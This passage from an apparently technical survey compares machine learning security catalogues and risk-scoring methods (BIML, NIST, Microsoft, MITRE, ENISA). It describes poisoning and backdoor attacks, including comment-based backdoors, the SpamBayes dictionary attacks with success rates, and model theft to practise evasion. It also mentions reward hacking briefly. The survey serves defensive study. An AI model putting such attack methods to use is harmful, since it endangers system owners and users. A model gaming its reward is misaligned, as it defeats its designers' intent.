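Papernot applied all ten of the 1975 ideas to machine learning 14 months before BIML's report appeared. McGraw and colleagues call Papernot's paper seminal but complain that it takes an operational view of protecting an existing system and "only begins to scratch the surface" of design.

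Two of Papernot's three proposed research directions include checking a running model's inputs and outputs and keeping records for audits. He organises his discussion by principle, so an engineer can't go through it component by component, and much of the paper describes open research problems.

Several of the measures Papernot proposes in *A Marauder's Map* are design decisions that a team has to make before training. One is to split sensitive data among many models and let them vote. If a hospital divides 10,000 patient records among 100 models, any one patient can change at most one vote, which limits what the result can reveal about that patient. Another is federated learning, where users' devices train on their own data and send back only changes to the model. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017), which Papernot co-wrote, had already used the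 same design principles as *A Marauder's Map* to judge two methods of training on private data.

Papernot also proposed a safeguard for online learning. After each batch of new data, the system trains a candidate model and compares it with the current one on held-out examples. If performance has changed too much, the system discards both the candidate and the batch. Papernot notes that this forces an attacker to work gradually. The safeguard probably would not have stopped the 500-step attack described earlier on a detector, because each step changed so little. Comparing the candidate with a fixed older model would catch the accumulated drift, but it would also flag legitimate changes.

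BIML's own controls include operational measures such as resetting online systems, reviewing query logs and monitoring production servers. Two of its main examples of secure design, cutting off access to training data and withholding uncertain answers, were already in Papernot's paper. BIML's complaint is therefore at best half right, although it did more than Papernot's paper to connect the principles to everyday engineering.

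## What the component view added to attack taxonomies

Researchers had been classifying attacks on machine learning for more than a decade before BIML drew its diagram. *Can machine learning be secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and Sears, 2006) contained a taxonomy of attacks, a variety of defences and a lower bound on the attacker's work. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues developed the taxonomy further and tried it out on a working spam filter. In October 2019, less than three months before BIML's report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft taxonomy for comment.

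### Three axes and a spam filter

Barreno and colleagues place every attack on three axes:

- **Influence:** a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack only sends inputs to a system that has already learned.
- **Security violation:** an integrity attack gets something harmful past the filter, while an availability attack makes the filter block legitimate messages.
- **Specificity:** a targeted attack concerns one particular message, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.

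The axes are independent, so they give eight kinds of attack. For example, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" could first send a harmless email reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that ignores word order can't distinguish them. If the filter retrains on the harmless message and learns to accept it, it will also accept the sales pitch. This is a causative, targeted integrity attack. A shopkeeper who trains a rival's filter to block customers' orders mounts a causative availability attack.

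The axes suit filters, which sort inputs into harmful and harmless. They are harder to apply to a translation program, which has no harmful inputs to block. They also do not cover stealing information, which Barreno and colleagues mention only as a topic for further research.

### NIST's draft and its successor

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, reviewed more than a dozen earlier papers and combined them into one hierarchy of attacks, defences and consequences. They classify attacks by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker sees at most some inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker is in between. Consequences have a separate branch because they depend on the defences as well as the attack, and may differ from what the attacker intended.

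NIST withdrew the 2019 draft in March 2023 and replaced it with AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats predictive and generative systems separately. It classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and gives each type an identifier. Both the draft and the 2025 edition exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

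### BIML's six attacks

BIML's own taxonomy is much smaller. It first appeared in the August 2019 article and has two kinds of attack and three targets:

| Target | Manipulation: changing how the system behaves | Extraction: getting secrets out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publishing false figures that a forecasting model will learn from | Recovering details of the training data |
| Input | Altering a stop sign so that a model reads it as a speed limit | Recovering a secret input from a public output |
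| Model | Publishing a model with hidden behaviour for others to adopt | Copying a model's behaviour or parameters |

Researchers had used "model inversion" for recovering both training data and inputs, and the grid removes this ambiguity by putting the two attacks in separate cells. It can also classify attacks on online systems, even though their inputs may become training data. McGraw and colleagues classify these attacks by their effect. Input manipulation changes the system's response to the malicious input itself, while data manipulation changes its response to later inputs.

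McGraw and colleagues describe their taxonomy as simpler than NIST's and more useful to people who have to secure a system. It is simpler, but some of what it omits matters to those people. The grid puts the watch seller and the shopkeeper in the same cell, although one wants the filter to let more through and the other wants it to block more. It also has no axis for what the attacker knows, even though McGraw and colleagues discuss white-box and black-box systems just before presenting it.

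Alongside the grid, BIML names three attack surfaces, or groups of places where an attacker can feed in, alter or read out data. Deployment, which includes the model and the software that runs it, is the easiest to reach, because an attacker can often study a public interface at length. Engineering is harder to reach but determines everything the system does, and sensitive data may be most exposed there. Data sources are the furthest from the system's behaviour but may be the easiest to manipulate unnoticed. For the lender, the three surfaces would be the scoring server, the data team's machines and the credit bureau.

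### Where do the top ten risks fit?

McGraw and colleagues don't place their top ten risks in the grid, but placing them there shows how far the list of risks goes beyond the list of attacks.

| Rank | Risk | Cell in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial examples | Input manipulation |
| 2 | Data poisoning | Data manipulation |
| 3 | Online system manipulation | Data manipulation, through the inputs |
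| 4 | Transfer learning attack | Model manipulation |
| 5 | Data confidentiality | Data extraction |
| 6 | Data trustworthiness | Data manipulation, in part |
| 7 | Reproducibility | None |
| 8 | Overfitting | None |
| 9 | Encoding integrity | None |
| 10 | Output integrity | None |

Data trustworthiness fits an attack taxonomy only partly, because a data source can also change or disappear without anyone tampering with it. Transfer learning is also a slightly loose fit, because BIML's definition includes base models that are merely unsuitable.

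Output integrity lacks a cell for a different reason than the other three. Changing a system's answer on its way to the user is plainly an attack, but this grid has no row for outputs. NIST's draft, by Tabassi and colleagues, partly filled that gap by including a system's physical output actions among the possible targets, though none of the techniques it lists is specifically an attack on outputs.

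Problems with reproducibility, overfitting and encoding integrity can do harm by themselves and can also help an attacker. Overfitting, for instance, makes a model easier to fool with adversarial examples. It also helps with membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Tabassi and colleagues explain that this attack exploits differences in the model's confidence on examples it has and hasn't seen, and overfitting tends to widen those differences. Overfitting therefore contributes to attacks in two cells of the grid, input manipulation and data extraction. A team that works through the attacks separately might adopt two defences before noticing the common cause.

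The comparison also shows gaps in the component view. Model theft has a cell in the grid and an entry among the 78 risks, but it isn't in the top ten. Input extraction is in neither the top ten nor the full list. BIML's example of input extraction is an attacker who infers parts of a patient's medical record from the dose that a model recommended. The nearest entry, "user risk", concerns what the owner of a remote service learns from its users, whereas in this example an outsider learns something from a published result. The four people who went through the system component by component had described this attack themselves but left it out of their list, and checking the risks against the grid would have revealed the omission.

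### An attack as a set of risks

McGraw and colleagues connect the two lists by describing an attack as a "coordinated exploit of a set of risks". Planting a backdoor through comments on web pages, for example, combines at least five of them:

1. `[raw:2:trustworthiness]` The training data come from pages where strangers can post.
2. `[assembly:6:filter]` The attacker knows how the filters work and writes comments that pass.
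3. `[data:1:poisoning]` A few hundred poisoned documents reach the training set.
4. `[eval:2:bad eval data]` The test set doesn't contain the trigger, so the model passes.
5. `[system:2:overconfidence]` Users trust the model and don't question an odd answer.

In the grid, this attack is simply data manipulation. Splitting it by component shows the engineer five places to intervene and who would have to act at each. The people who assemble the data could strip out comment sections, which should stop this version of the attack. The testers can do much less, because they don't know the trigger.

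Attack taxonomies usually file a defence under the attack it counters, which can hide where someone has to build it. Tabassi and colleagues list adversarial training under defences against attacks on a model in use, but note that the defender applies the defences in this group earlier, during training. Someone who became responsible for the model only at deployment would be too late to apply them. BIML's component layout avoids this problem in principle, but most of its entries have no control attached, so it more often shows engineers a good place for a control than which control to use.

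### Stages that attackers had left alone

NIST's 2019 taxonomy summarized published research, which had concentrated on a few stages. It has a training phase and a "testing" phase, by which it means the model in use. It has no category for attacks on the evaluation that decides whether to release a model, which happens between those phases. BIML lists seven evaluation risks.

Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) raised a similar objection during the draft's comment period. SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* considers the benchmark data a company uses to check that a running system still works. An attacker could alter these data to make a good model look bad, so that the company wastes money on retraining, or to make a failing model look good, so that people keep relying on it. The draft had a label for the first attack but not for the second. BIML's diagram doesn't solve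 this problem either, because it shows evaluation only before deployment.

Like a review of components, a taxonomy with independent axes can help anticipate attacks, because its empty cells hint at attacks nobody has recorded yet. Barreno and colleagues found hardly any exploratory availability attacks on learning components, so they imagined a spammer sending a flood of pictures to a filter whose image analysis is slow. Vassilev and colleagues now list a class of "energy-latency" attacks that require only the ability to query a model. McGraw and colleagues found few examples of model manipulation in 2019 but kept the cell because they could imagine someone publishing a booby-trapped model. The 2025 NIST edition includes a category for such supply-chain attacks.

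Attack taxonomies can help anticipate attacks too, but the component view also covers places where an attack wouldn't be specific to machine learning, such as a shared data store or the settings file for the inference software.

### What an attacker model makes measurable

The best argument for attack taxonomies is that they lead directly to experiments. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker chooses which inputs to send. In a causative attack, the attacker also influences the training data. The algorithm then produces a classifier *f*, and the result of the game is the total cost of its answers on an evaluation set *E*:

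$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C\bigl(x,f(x),y\bigr)$$

Here *x* is a message, *y* is its true label and *C* is the cost to the defender of the answer *f*(*x*). The three axes determine the form of the game. The influence axis specifies whether the attacker can alter the training data. The large costs come from spam that gets through in an integrity attack and from blocked legitimate mail in an availability attack. In a targeted attack, a few messages account for most of the cost.

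They applied this to SpamBayes, a popular spam filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. In their "dictionary attack", the attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The user correctly marks them as spam, and the filter retrains and gives those words higher spam scores. The training inboxes held about 1,000 messages, of which 1%, or roughly ten, were attack emails.

Before the attack, the filter recognised 97% of legitimate mail. Attack emails containing an English dictionary reduced this to 66%, and those containing 90,000 common words from internet newsgroups reduced it to 47%. An idealised attack that included every possible word reduced it to 4.6%.

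They then tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. For each new message, it trains the filter with and without that message and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. The defence caught every dictionary email and brought recognition of legitimate mail back to 95%. Training took about a hundred times as long, though they hadn't tried to optimise the code. Papernot later proposed much the same check for whole batches of data.

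The defence did much worse against a "focused attack" on one expected email, such as a competitor's bid. The defence looks for messages that do general damage, and the attack messages did very little. The attack worked better when the attacker guessed more of the words in the target email. With 10% guessed, the undefended filter still accepted 78% of the targets as legitimate. With 50% guessed it accepted 5.8%, and with 90% none. When the attacker guessed all the words, the defence rescued only 21% of the targets. These figures come from 35 target emails, but the trend is clear.

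BIML's entry on poisoning can't support this kind of test. Its advice to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker controls, "and to what extent", matches a sentence in the 2010 paper almost word for word. Barreno and colleagues then determined how much control was enough to ruin a particular filter. An engineer with only BIML's list couldn't tell whether an attacker who controlled ten emails in a thousand would do minor or serious damage.

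An explicit attacker can even make some limits provable. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li about an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction *β* of the training examples. If the learner must keep its error rate below *ε*, the attacker can in general prevent this whenever

$$\beta\geq\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target error rate of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the data. SpamBayes failed at 1%, which is consistent with the bound because a particular filter can be far more fragile than the theory requires.

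A precise attacker model doesn't guarantee good measurements. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field routinely can't be compared because the assumptions and methods differ. New defences often look powerful until somebody tries an attack that their designers hadn't foreseen. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it too. White-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model, are useful here because they test the worst case, even if few real attackers know that much.

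### Does a security risk need an attacker?

NIST's taxonomies cover only deliberate attacks. The slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) separate adversarial risks from "inherent" ones, such as errors and implementation flaws, and leave the inherent ones to other standards. Microsoft's catalogue of the same period included both, as intentional and unintentional failures.

McGraw objects to the name "adversarial machine learning". Huang, Joseph and colleagues used it as the title of a 2011 paper, which defined the field as the study of machine learning techniques that work against an opponent. In slides from 2022, McGraw argues that the name implies an attacker "doing the hard stuff", but that some security risks don't require one. He prefers "machine learning security" and adds that insecure systems invite attacks.

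*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) argues that accidents and attacks call for different tools, and that funders and companies can set priorities better if they keep the two apart. One of its examples is the checksum, a short number computed from a message so that the receiver can detect accidental damage. It doesn't protect against an attacker, who can change the message and compute a new checksum. Detecting deliberate changes takes a secret key, as in the message authentication code that protects stock prices. An engineer who thinks of both problems as "data integrity" could easily pick the wrong tool.

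Probability also works differently for accidents and attacks. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake on one input in a million and receives 1,000 inputs a day. Honest users will run into the mistake about once every three years, but an attacker who finds the input can submit it every day. Past failures are a reasonable guide to the accident rate, but they help very little in predicting attacks. BIML's top ten ranks both kinds of risk together and gives no method for weighing one against the other.

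In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) favour managing the two together, but SEI makes the most convincing case for doing so, using an example of one model in two places. The model counts the people in a video and misses some who are wearing winter hats. Above a door that opens with a badge and a PIN, this is a security problem, because someone in a hat can follow an employee in without being counted. In a pharmacy that counts its queue to plan staffing, the same error only makes the figures less accurate. Even a hat designed to fool the model would not breach the pharmacy's security policy, which protects customers' identities and does not cover accuracy.

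On this view, a failure is a security violation if it breaks the system's policy, regardless of anyone's intent. This is a better test than asking whether there is an attacker. It justifies BIML's decision to include overfitting and bad encoding, since either could leave a system vulnerable. But it also means nobody can say in general which of the 78 entries are security risks, because a generic system has no policy.

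The broad list is the safer choice for a design review, because the designers have to decide how to encode the data and test the model anyway, and they can't yet know which mistakes somebody will exploit. The list is harder to use when a team has to rank the entries or choose tests, because BIML uses "risk" for attacks, weaknesses and accidents alike. Before doing either, the lender should note beside each entry which of its own security rules a failure would break, and whether anyone would gain by causing it.

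## Other catalogues of whole-system risk, 2019 to 2021

Between November 2019 and December 2020, Microsoft, MITRE (a research organisation) and ENISA (the European Union's cybersecurity agency) also published lists of what can go wrong in machine learning systems. BIML wrote for design engineers, but these organisations had other readers in mind, so they organised their lists differently.

### Microsoft and Harvard's list of failures

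Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) to give developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Their unit of analysis is the failure. They list 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

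For each attack, the paper lists whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker has to know, and whether the attacker breaks through access controls in the traditional sense. In seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker does not. In one example, researchers copied a credit-risk model hosted by the online service BigML in ten minutes, with 1,150 queries, by using the service as any customer could. This classification would be useful to a lawyer, and BIML's list has nothing similar. The paper also raises the question of whether the main US computer crime law would cover somebody who tampers with a published model.

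Several of the unintentional failures come from research on AI safety. One is reward hacking, in which a system that learns by trial and error finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Others include blurred or tilted images and unrealistic testing. BIML's accidents are more mundane, such as overfitting or losing the accents in Spanish text. If a bank's staff mislabel 10,000 payments by mistake, none of the six unintentional failures clearly applies.

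Siva Kumar and colleagues also list the chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning. Two of them worked for Microsoft and may have known more than outsiders did, but their entry adds little to the evidence because it cites only the company's uninformative apology.

### Questions for a design review

*Failure Modes* deliberately prescribes no defences and refers engineers to a companion document for them. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote that document, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, for security design reviews. They observe that security engineers and data scientists usually have different skills, so they provide questions that both groups can discuss.

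Reviewers should assume that an attacker has already compromised the training data and its supplier. They then ask how the team would notice, whether it could trace a bad record to when it entered the dataset, and whether it could return to an earlier model. They also ask how the team would attack its own data sources if it wanted to harm a competitor.

The second half of the document goes through the 11 attacks from *Failure Modes*. It gives comparable attacks on ordinary software, advice on mitigation, and severity ratings for all but membership inference, which Marshall and colleagues leave to privacy staff.

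All 11 attacks come with some advice, whereas most of BIML's risks have no control of their own. The advice varies in quality. A team can easily round its model's confidence scores. But against a malicious provider who recovers training data, the document recommends homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data, and says that Microsoft had invested little in it. The advice on targeted poisoning depends on false records looking unusual, and includes an improved version of Reject On Negative Impact, the spam filter defence that did badly against focused attacks.

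Marshall and colleagues cover infrastructure better than BIML does. They include data stores and the machines that host them in the review, and they count both data providers and makers of open-source software as suppliers. They also point out that the ordinary software underneath a model is still easier to attack than the model itself.

### A matrix of attackers' steps

Security analysts, who watch running systems for intrusions, often use ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a survey in which more than 80% of companies used it. In October 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and 11 other organisations, including BIML, released a similar catalogue for machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. This table groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal at each step. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks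 against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), the organisations copied ATT&CK's format so that analysts wouldn't have to learn a new one.

This format suits attacks that mix old and new methods. Microsoft had found that attackers combine techniques specific to machine learning with phishing and with moving between machines on a network. It had also found that attackers steal a model in order to evade it. They can practise on the copy in private before attacking the original. BIML lists model theft and adversarial examples under different components, so its layout doesn't show this sequence. VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* quotes MITRE's Mikel Rodriguez on the need to consider how vulnerabilities "play off one another".

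The matrix also uses a different idea of a threat model from much academic work. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that machine learning researchers usually use the term for an assumption they state in advance, such as that the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, while security staff use it for a finding about what attackers can do or have done. Assuming small changes makes the mathematics easier, but an attacker who can write to a file can usually change it as much as they like.

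Microsoft says that the matrix is "grounded in real attacks" and that the company and MITRE checked that the methods work against production systems. A draft introduction to the project, hosted by Hack Liberty, lists a mix of cases, including "Tay Poisoning", an evasion of a Proofpoint product, a misconfiguration at the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and an exercise by Microsoft's own red team, whose job is to attack the company's systems. An exercise can show that an attack works, but not how often criminals try it.

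### ENISA's assets and life cycle

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) begins with the assets an organisation has to protect. It divides the life of a system into 12 phases, from defining a business goal to checking whether the model was worth building, and sorts assets into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and their environment, and "artefacts" such as access lists and data policies. It then describes 74 threats and lists the assets each one affects. ENISA intended the report for governments, companies and researchers, as a basis for later risk assessments in particular industries.

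ENISA's catalogue covers a wider range of problems than any of the others, including outages, natural disasters, breaches of contract and dependence on a single supplier (which ENISA concedes isn't necessarily a security threat). It puts accidents in their own categories, and ten of the 19 entries under unintentional damage also appear under malicious activity. This makes sense because a wrong label does the same harm whether or not it was intentional. But many threats overlap. For example, ENISA lists "manipulation of labelled data" and "label manipulation or weak labelling" separately, so its total of 74 is no better a measure of danger than BIML's 78.

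ENISA lists both BIML and Microsoft's guidance among its sources. Its entry on model tuning repeats, almost word for word, BIML's remark that changes to hyperparameters would make an ideal insider attack. Another entry uses BIML's term "online system manipulation" to mean replacing the model with a backdoored one, whereas BIML uses it to mean retraining a system through its inputs. Merging the two lists by name would therefore confuse two different problems.

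In a footnote to its report, ENISA assumes that data sources are already protected and secure, although its list of threats includes data poisoning and compromised data providers. ENISA may have assumed this only to simplify the life-cycle diagram, but a reader who takes it literally would have no reason to check the public datasets that the report lists as assets.

### Why model flaws are hard to report and patch

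Someone who finds a security flaw in an ordinary program usually tells its maker, who prepares a patch before the flaw becomes public. The flaw gets an identifier in CVE, a public register with about 140,000 entries in August 2020, and a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. Security teams then scan their machines for affected versions. Spring and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers too.

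Their main example was a warning from their own institute that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing. Gradient descent has no owner to notify. Nobody knew a secure way to use it, so the entry would stay open indefinitely. Scanners can't easily detect which products contain such a model. Researchers in this field also normally publish attacks without warning anyone first.

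The flaw was also hard to score. CVSS scores assume a reasonable worst case, which here might be a remote attacker making a self-driving car crash without special access or any help from a user. This gives the maximum score of 10, even if no secrets leak. The same flaw in a pharmacy's queue counter would only produce a wrong count, but it gets the same score because the score is for the algorithm, which people use in both places.

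Spring and colleagues then considered giving identifiers to individual trained models, using the example of a T-shirt whose pattern hides its wearer from two popular person detectors. Advice at this level can be more specific. For example, a site could switch to infrared cameras, because a deceptive heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one. But public models have many copies and variants, and in 2020 every released model would have needed an open entry, because none could withstand an attacker who knew its defences. A registered flaw in Apple's Face ID may already be an example of a model-level entry. Apple fixed it by improving its machine learning models, but gave no details.

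The CVE rules seemed to favour registering the gradient descent flaw, but several analysts at the institute thought it was a general type of weakness. The paper makes no final recommendation. The analysts have a good case, since security teams use CVE entries mainly as a list of things to fix. A separate register lists types of weakness, and in 2020 it contained only one of Microsoft's 11 attacks.

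### One poisoned dataset in each catalogue

Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector partly on a volunteer-maintained public dataset of two million card payments. An attacker signs up as a contributor and adds 300 false records of a particular kind of payment made to new online shops, all labelled legitimate. If this is enough to make the detector accept such payments, the attacker can then open a shop and charge stolen cards.

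*Failure Modes* classifies this as a targeted poisoning attack on integrity in which the attacker has bypassed no access controls. That classification is correct, but it doesn't identify where the bank could have stopped the attack.

Marshall and colleagues would rate the attack as critical. Their questions might have helped beforehand, especially the one about tracing a record to its origin. Their recommended daily check for changes in the data probably wouldn't have helped, because the false records are only about 0.015% of the dataset and the bank may have downloaded it just once.

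An analyst using the Threat Matrix would record that the attacker gains access to the dataset, poisons it, waits for the bank to train on it and then evades the detector. This record could help other banks recognise the method, but the early steps happen on somebody else's website, where the bank's analysts can't see them.

ENISA would list the public dataset as the affected asset, in the data ingestion and exploration phases. At least four threats in its catalogue fit: data poisoning, a backdoor in training data, manipulated labels and a compromised data provider. Two people could easily classify the same incident differently, and neither would find a specific control for it.

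The bank's detector couldn't get a CVE identifier, because the CVE rules exclude products that are neither licensable nor publicly available. Spring and colleagues leave open whether a dataset could have one. If there is no identifier, other banks that used the same data might never hear about the problem. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to ask whether a data provider can report compromises to its users.

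BIML would split the incident into several risks, as with the backdoor planted through web comments. The bank would see more places where it could act, but the poisoning entry lists no control of its own.

If a careless volunteer had added the 300 records by mistake, the detector would have the same hole. ENISA's list and BIML's entry on trustworthiness still cover this case. *Failure Modes* has no category that fits it well, and the Threat Matrix has nothing to record until a fraudster discovers the hole.

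### Comparison with BIML

| Catalogue | Attackers | Accidents | Infrastructure | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGraw and colleagues | Included, but with little on their aims or knowledge | Many engineering mistakes | Mostly left to other guidance | For a minority of risks |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 11 attacks | Six failures | One entry, on software dependencies | None |
| Marshall and colleagues | The same 11 attacks | Only in some review questions | Data stores, suppliers and libraries | Some advice for every attack |
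| Threat Matrix | Steps and cases | Only if somebody exploits them | Ordinary intrusion methods | Meant to guide detection and response |
| ENISA | Seven groups, from criminals to competitors | Several categories | A group of assets, with cloud services covered briefly | Left to later work |

For someone designing a new system, the Microsoft guidance by Marshall and colleagues is the closest alternative to BIML's list. It is probably easier to use in a meeting because it consists largely of questions, but BIML covers evaluation and ordinary engineering mistakes much better. A team could go through BIML's nine components and use Microsoft's questions and mitigations at each one.

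Agreement among the catalogues, on poisoning for example, is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is partly the result of the groups reading one another's work. Marshall and colleagues organised their threats around *Failure Modes*, BIML contributed to the Threat Matrix, and ENISA used all three groups' work.

### Was BIML first?

Both Microsoft documents appeared two months before BIML's report, which is dated 13 January 2020. Marshall and colleagues wrote theirs explicitly for design reviews, although Dark Reading presented attention to design as the main difference between BIML's report and previous work. Siva Kumar and colleagues had developed a first version of their list in 2018. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) mentions an earlier Microsoft paper that both documents build on.

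BIML appears to have published the first full ARA of a generic machine learning system, with risks for each component and for the whole. Microsoft's documents don't go through a system in that way, and ENISA's life-cycle analysis came 11 months after BIML's report. Others had already combined attacks and accidents in one list and brought machine learning into security design reviews.

### The catalogues in 2026

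The Threat Matrix has changed the most. According to Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia, more organisations joined in 2021 and the second version became MITRE ATLAS. ATLAS describes cases as well as attackers' aims and techniques, and draws on real incidents, red-team demonstrations and academic research.

Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* still refers developers to the company's 2019 guidance for generative applications that handle sensitive data, but for agents that operate other software it recommends a newer list from OWASP, a non-profit software security group. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that threat modelling developed around software with predictable inputs and outputs, which generative systems don't have.

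Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) lists evasion, model inversion, inference and extraction among its threats. It omits poisoning, although Marshall and colleagues had called it the greatest security threat in machine learning. Microsoft has also built Counterfit, a tool for testing models against attacks.

ENISA's report was the first in a series, according to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*. Later reports include *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (December 2021), which ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists alongside the first.

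Other writers discuss how to report flaws. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that existing disclosure and management practices can help. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, places more emphasis on changing those practices. It notes that published attacks often ignore practical obstacles, such as gaining access, changing light or a second sensor, and recommends that people who report a flaw try harder to supply a working attack.

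## Methods for calculating risk in a particular system

A lender can use a catalogue to identify what might go wrong with its loan-scoring service, but not to decide which problem to fix first. BIML's ranking isn't enough to decide this either, because it reflects four people's judgement of a generic system. From late 2020, several groups tried to score or calculate risks for specific systems. They had few records of attacks, so they relied on questionnaires, existing severity ratings, experts' estimates and, later, experiments.

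### Scoring the defences

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework, which HP Labs helped to develop, for scoring how well an organisation protects the things it cares about. The assessor first lists the assets and tasks that depend on machine learning and rates the importance of each from 1 to 100. The assessor then scores each of 31 "evaluation factors" from 0 to 1 for how well the organisation has implemented it. The factors cover data, models, the execution environment and general security controls. Computational redundancy, for example, scores lowest if a single model produces every answer, higher if two models have to agree, and highest if several models vote.

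Each factor has a fixed base weight *b*, from 0 to 5, for how much it contributes to confidentiality, and similar weights for integrity and availability. The assessor adds a rating *m*, also from 0 to 5, for how much the factor helps to protect a particular asset. If *S* is the implementation score, the asset's protection score is

$$P=\frac{\sum_i b_i m_i S_i}{\sum_i b_i m_i}$$

In the paper's example, two factors protect the confidentiality of one asset. Data storage has *b* = 2 and *m* = 2, and robust model training has *b* = 4 and *m* = 5, so multiplying *b* by *m* gives weights of 4 and 20. If a company scores 0.9 on storage and 0.3 on training, its protection score is (4 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3) / 24 = 0.40. Raising the storage score to 1 would add less than 0.02, while raising the training score to 0.6 would add 0.25. The framework repeats this calculation for every asset, multiplies each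 result by the asset's share of the total value, and adds the products. It keeps separate totals for preventing incidents and for responding to them.

A high score can be misleading, because the formula divides by the total weight of the factors the assessor has linked to an asset. One asset in the example depends on a single factor, whose base weight for preventing loss of availability is only 1 out of 5. The asset still gets a perfect score of 1 if the company implements that factor fully. The formulas also leave out the chance of an attack. They provide a useful measure of how thoroughly an organisation has implemented certain controls, but they don't measure its risk.

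Breier and colleagues also suggest how to spend a limited budget. They assume that the cost of a factor rises quickly at first, levels off, and rises quickly again near perfection:

$$Y=\frac{Y_{\max}}{2}\left[(2S-1)^3+1\right]$$

In their example, a search for the best value gives scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for the three factors. The curve largely determines this result, because for a single factor whose benefit grows in proportion to its score, the cost per unit of protection is lowest at *S* = 0.75, however expensive the factor is. They give no cost data to support the curve. The framework's only test is their invented example, which has three factors and four assets.

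### From failures to threats

In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) describe STRIDE-AI, a method they first presented in 2021. It begins with failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that spread from the military to aerospace, nuclear power and car making. Analysts list what each part of a system should do, how it could fail, and the effects of each failure.

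Engineers often rank failures by a risk priority number, which is severity times occurrence times detectability. They usually rate all three from 1 to 10. Confusingly, a high detectability rating means the failure is hard to detect. Suppose a lender rates deliberately falsified repayment labels at 8 × 2 × 9 and mistakes in filling in missing incomes at 4 × 9 × 4. Both come to 144, though the first is a rare, serious attack and the second is a common, minor error. The ratings are also only ranks, so a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a 4, and it isn't clear what the product of the ratings measures.

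Mauri and Damiani don't calculate risk priority numbers. They use the analysis to find failures and then match these to STRIDE, Microsoft's six types of threat. Each type violates one security property, which they redefine for machine learning:

| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The output verifiably came from the model |
| Tampering | Integrity | Unauthorised people can't change or add to the information a model uses or produces |
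| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output |
| Denial of service | Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised people can submit inputs and receive outputs |

Engineers often stop training when the error on the validation set rises, since that is a sign of overfitting. Altering even one example in this set may raise the error enough to end training too early. This is tampering, which damages integrity. It is also denial of service, which damages availability, because the model may be useless even if it answers every query promptly.

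Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Devices at each station sign the sensor readings and send them to the energy company, which adds labels and passes the data to another platform for training. To find ways of tampering with this data, Mauri and Damiani drew a tree of possible attacks. An attacker could insert false readings or flip the labels. The signatures prevent false readings, but the company adds the labels after the devices have signed, so an attacker could still flip them. Mauri and Damiani found this design flaw without using any scores.

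To rank the threats they used DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme that averages five ratings from 1 to 10:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing the training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering with the training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering with the model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

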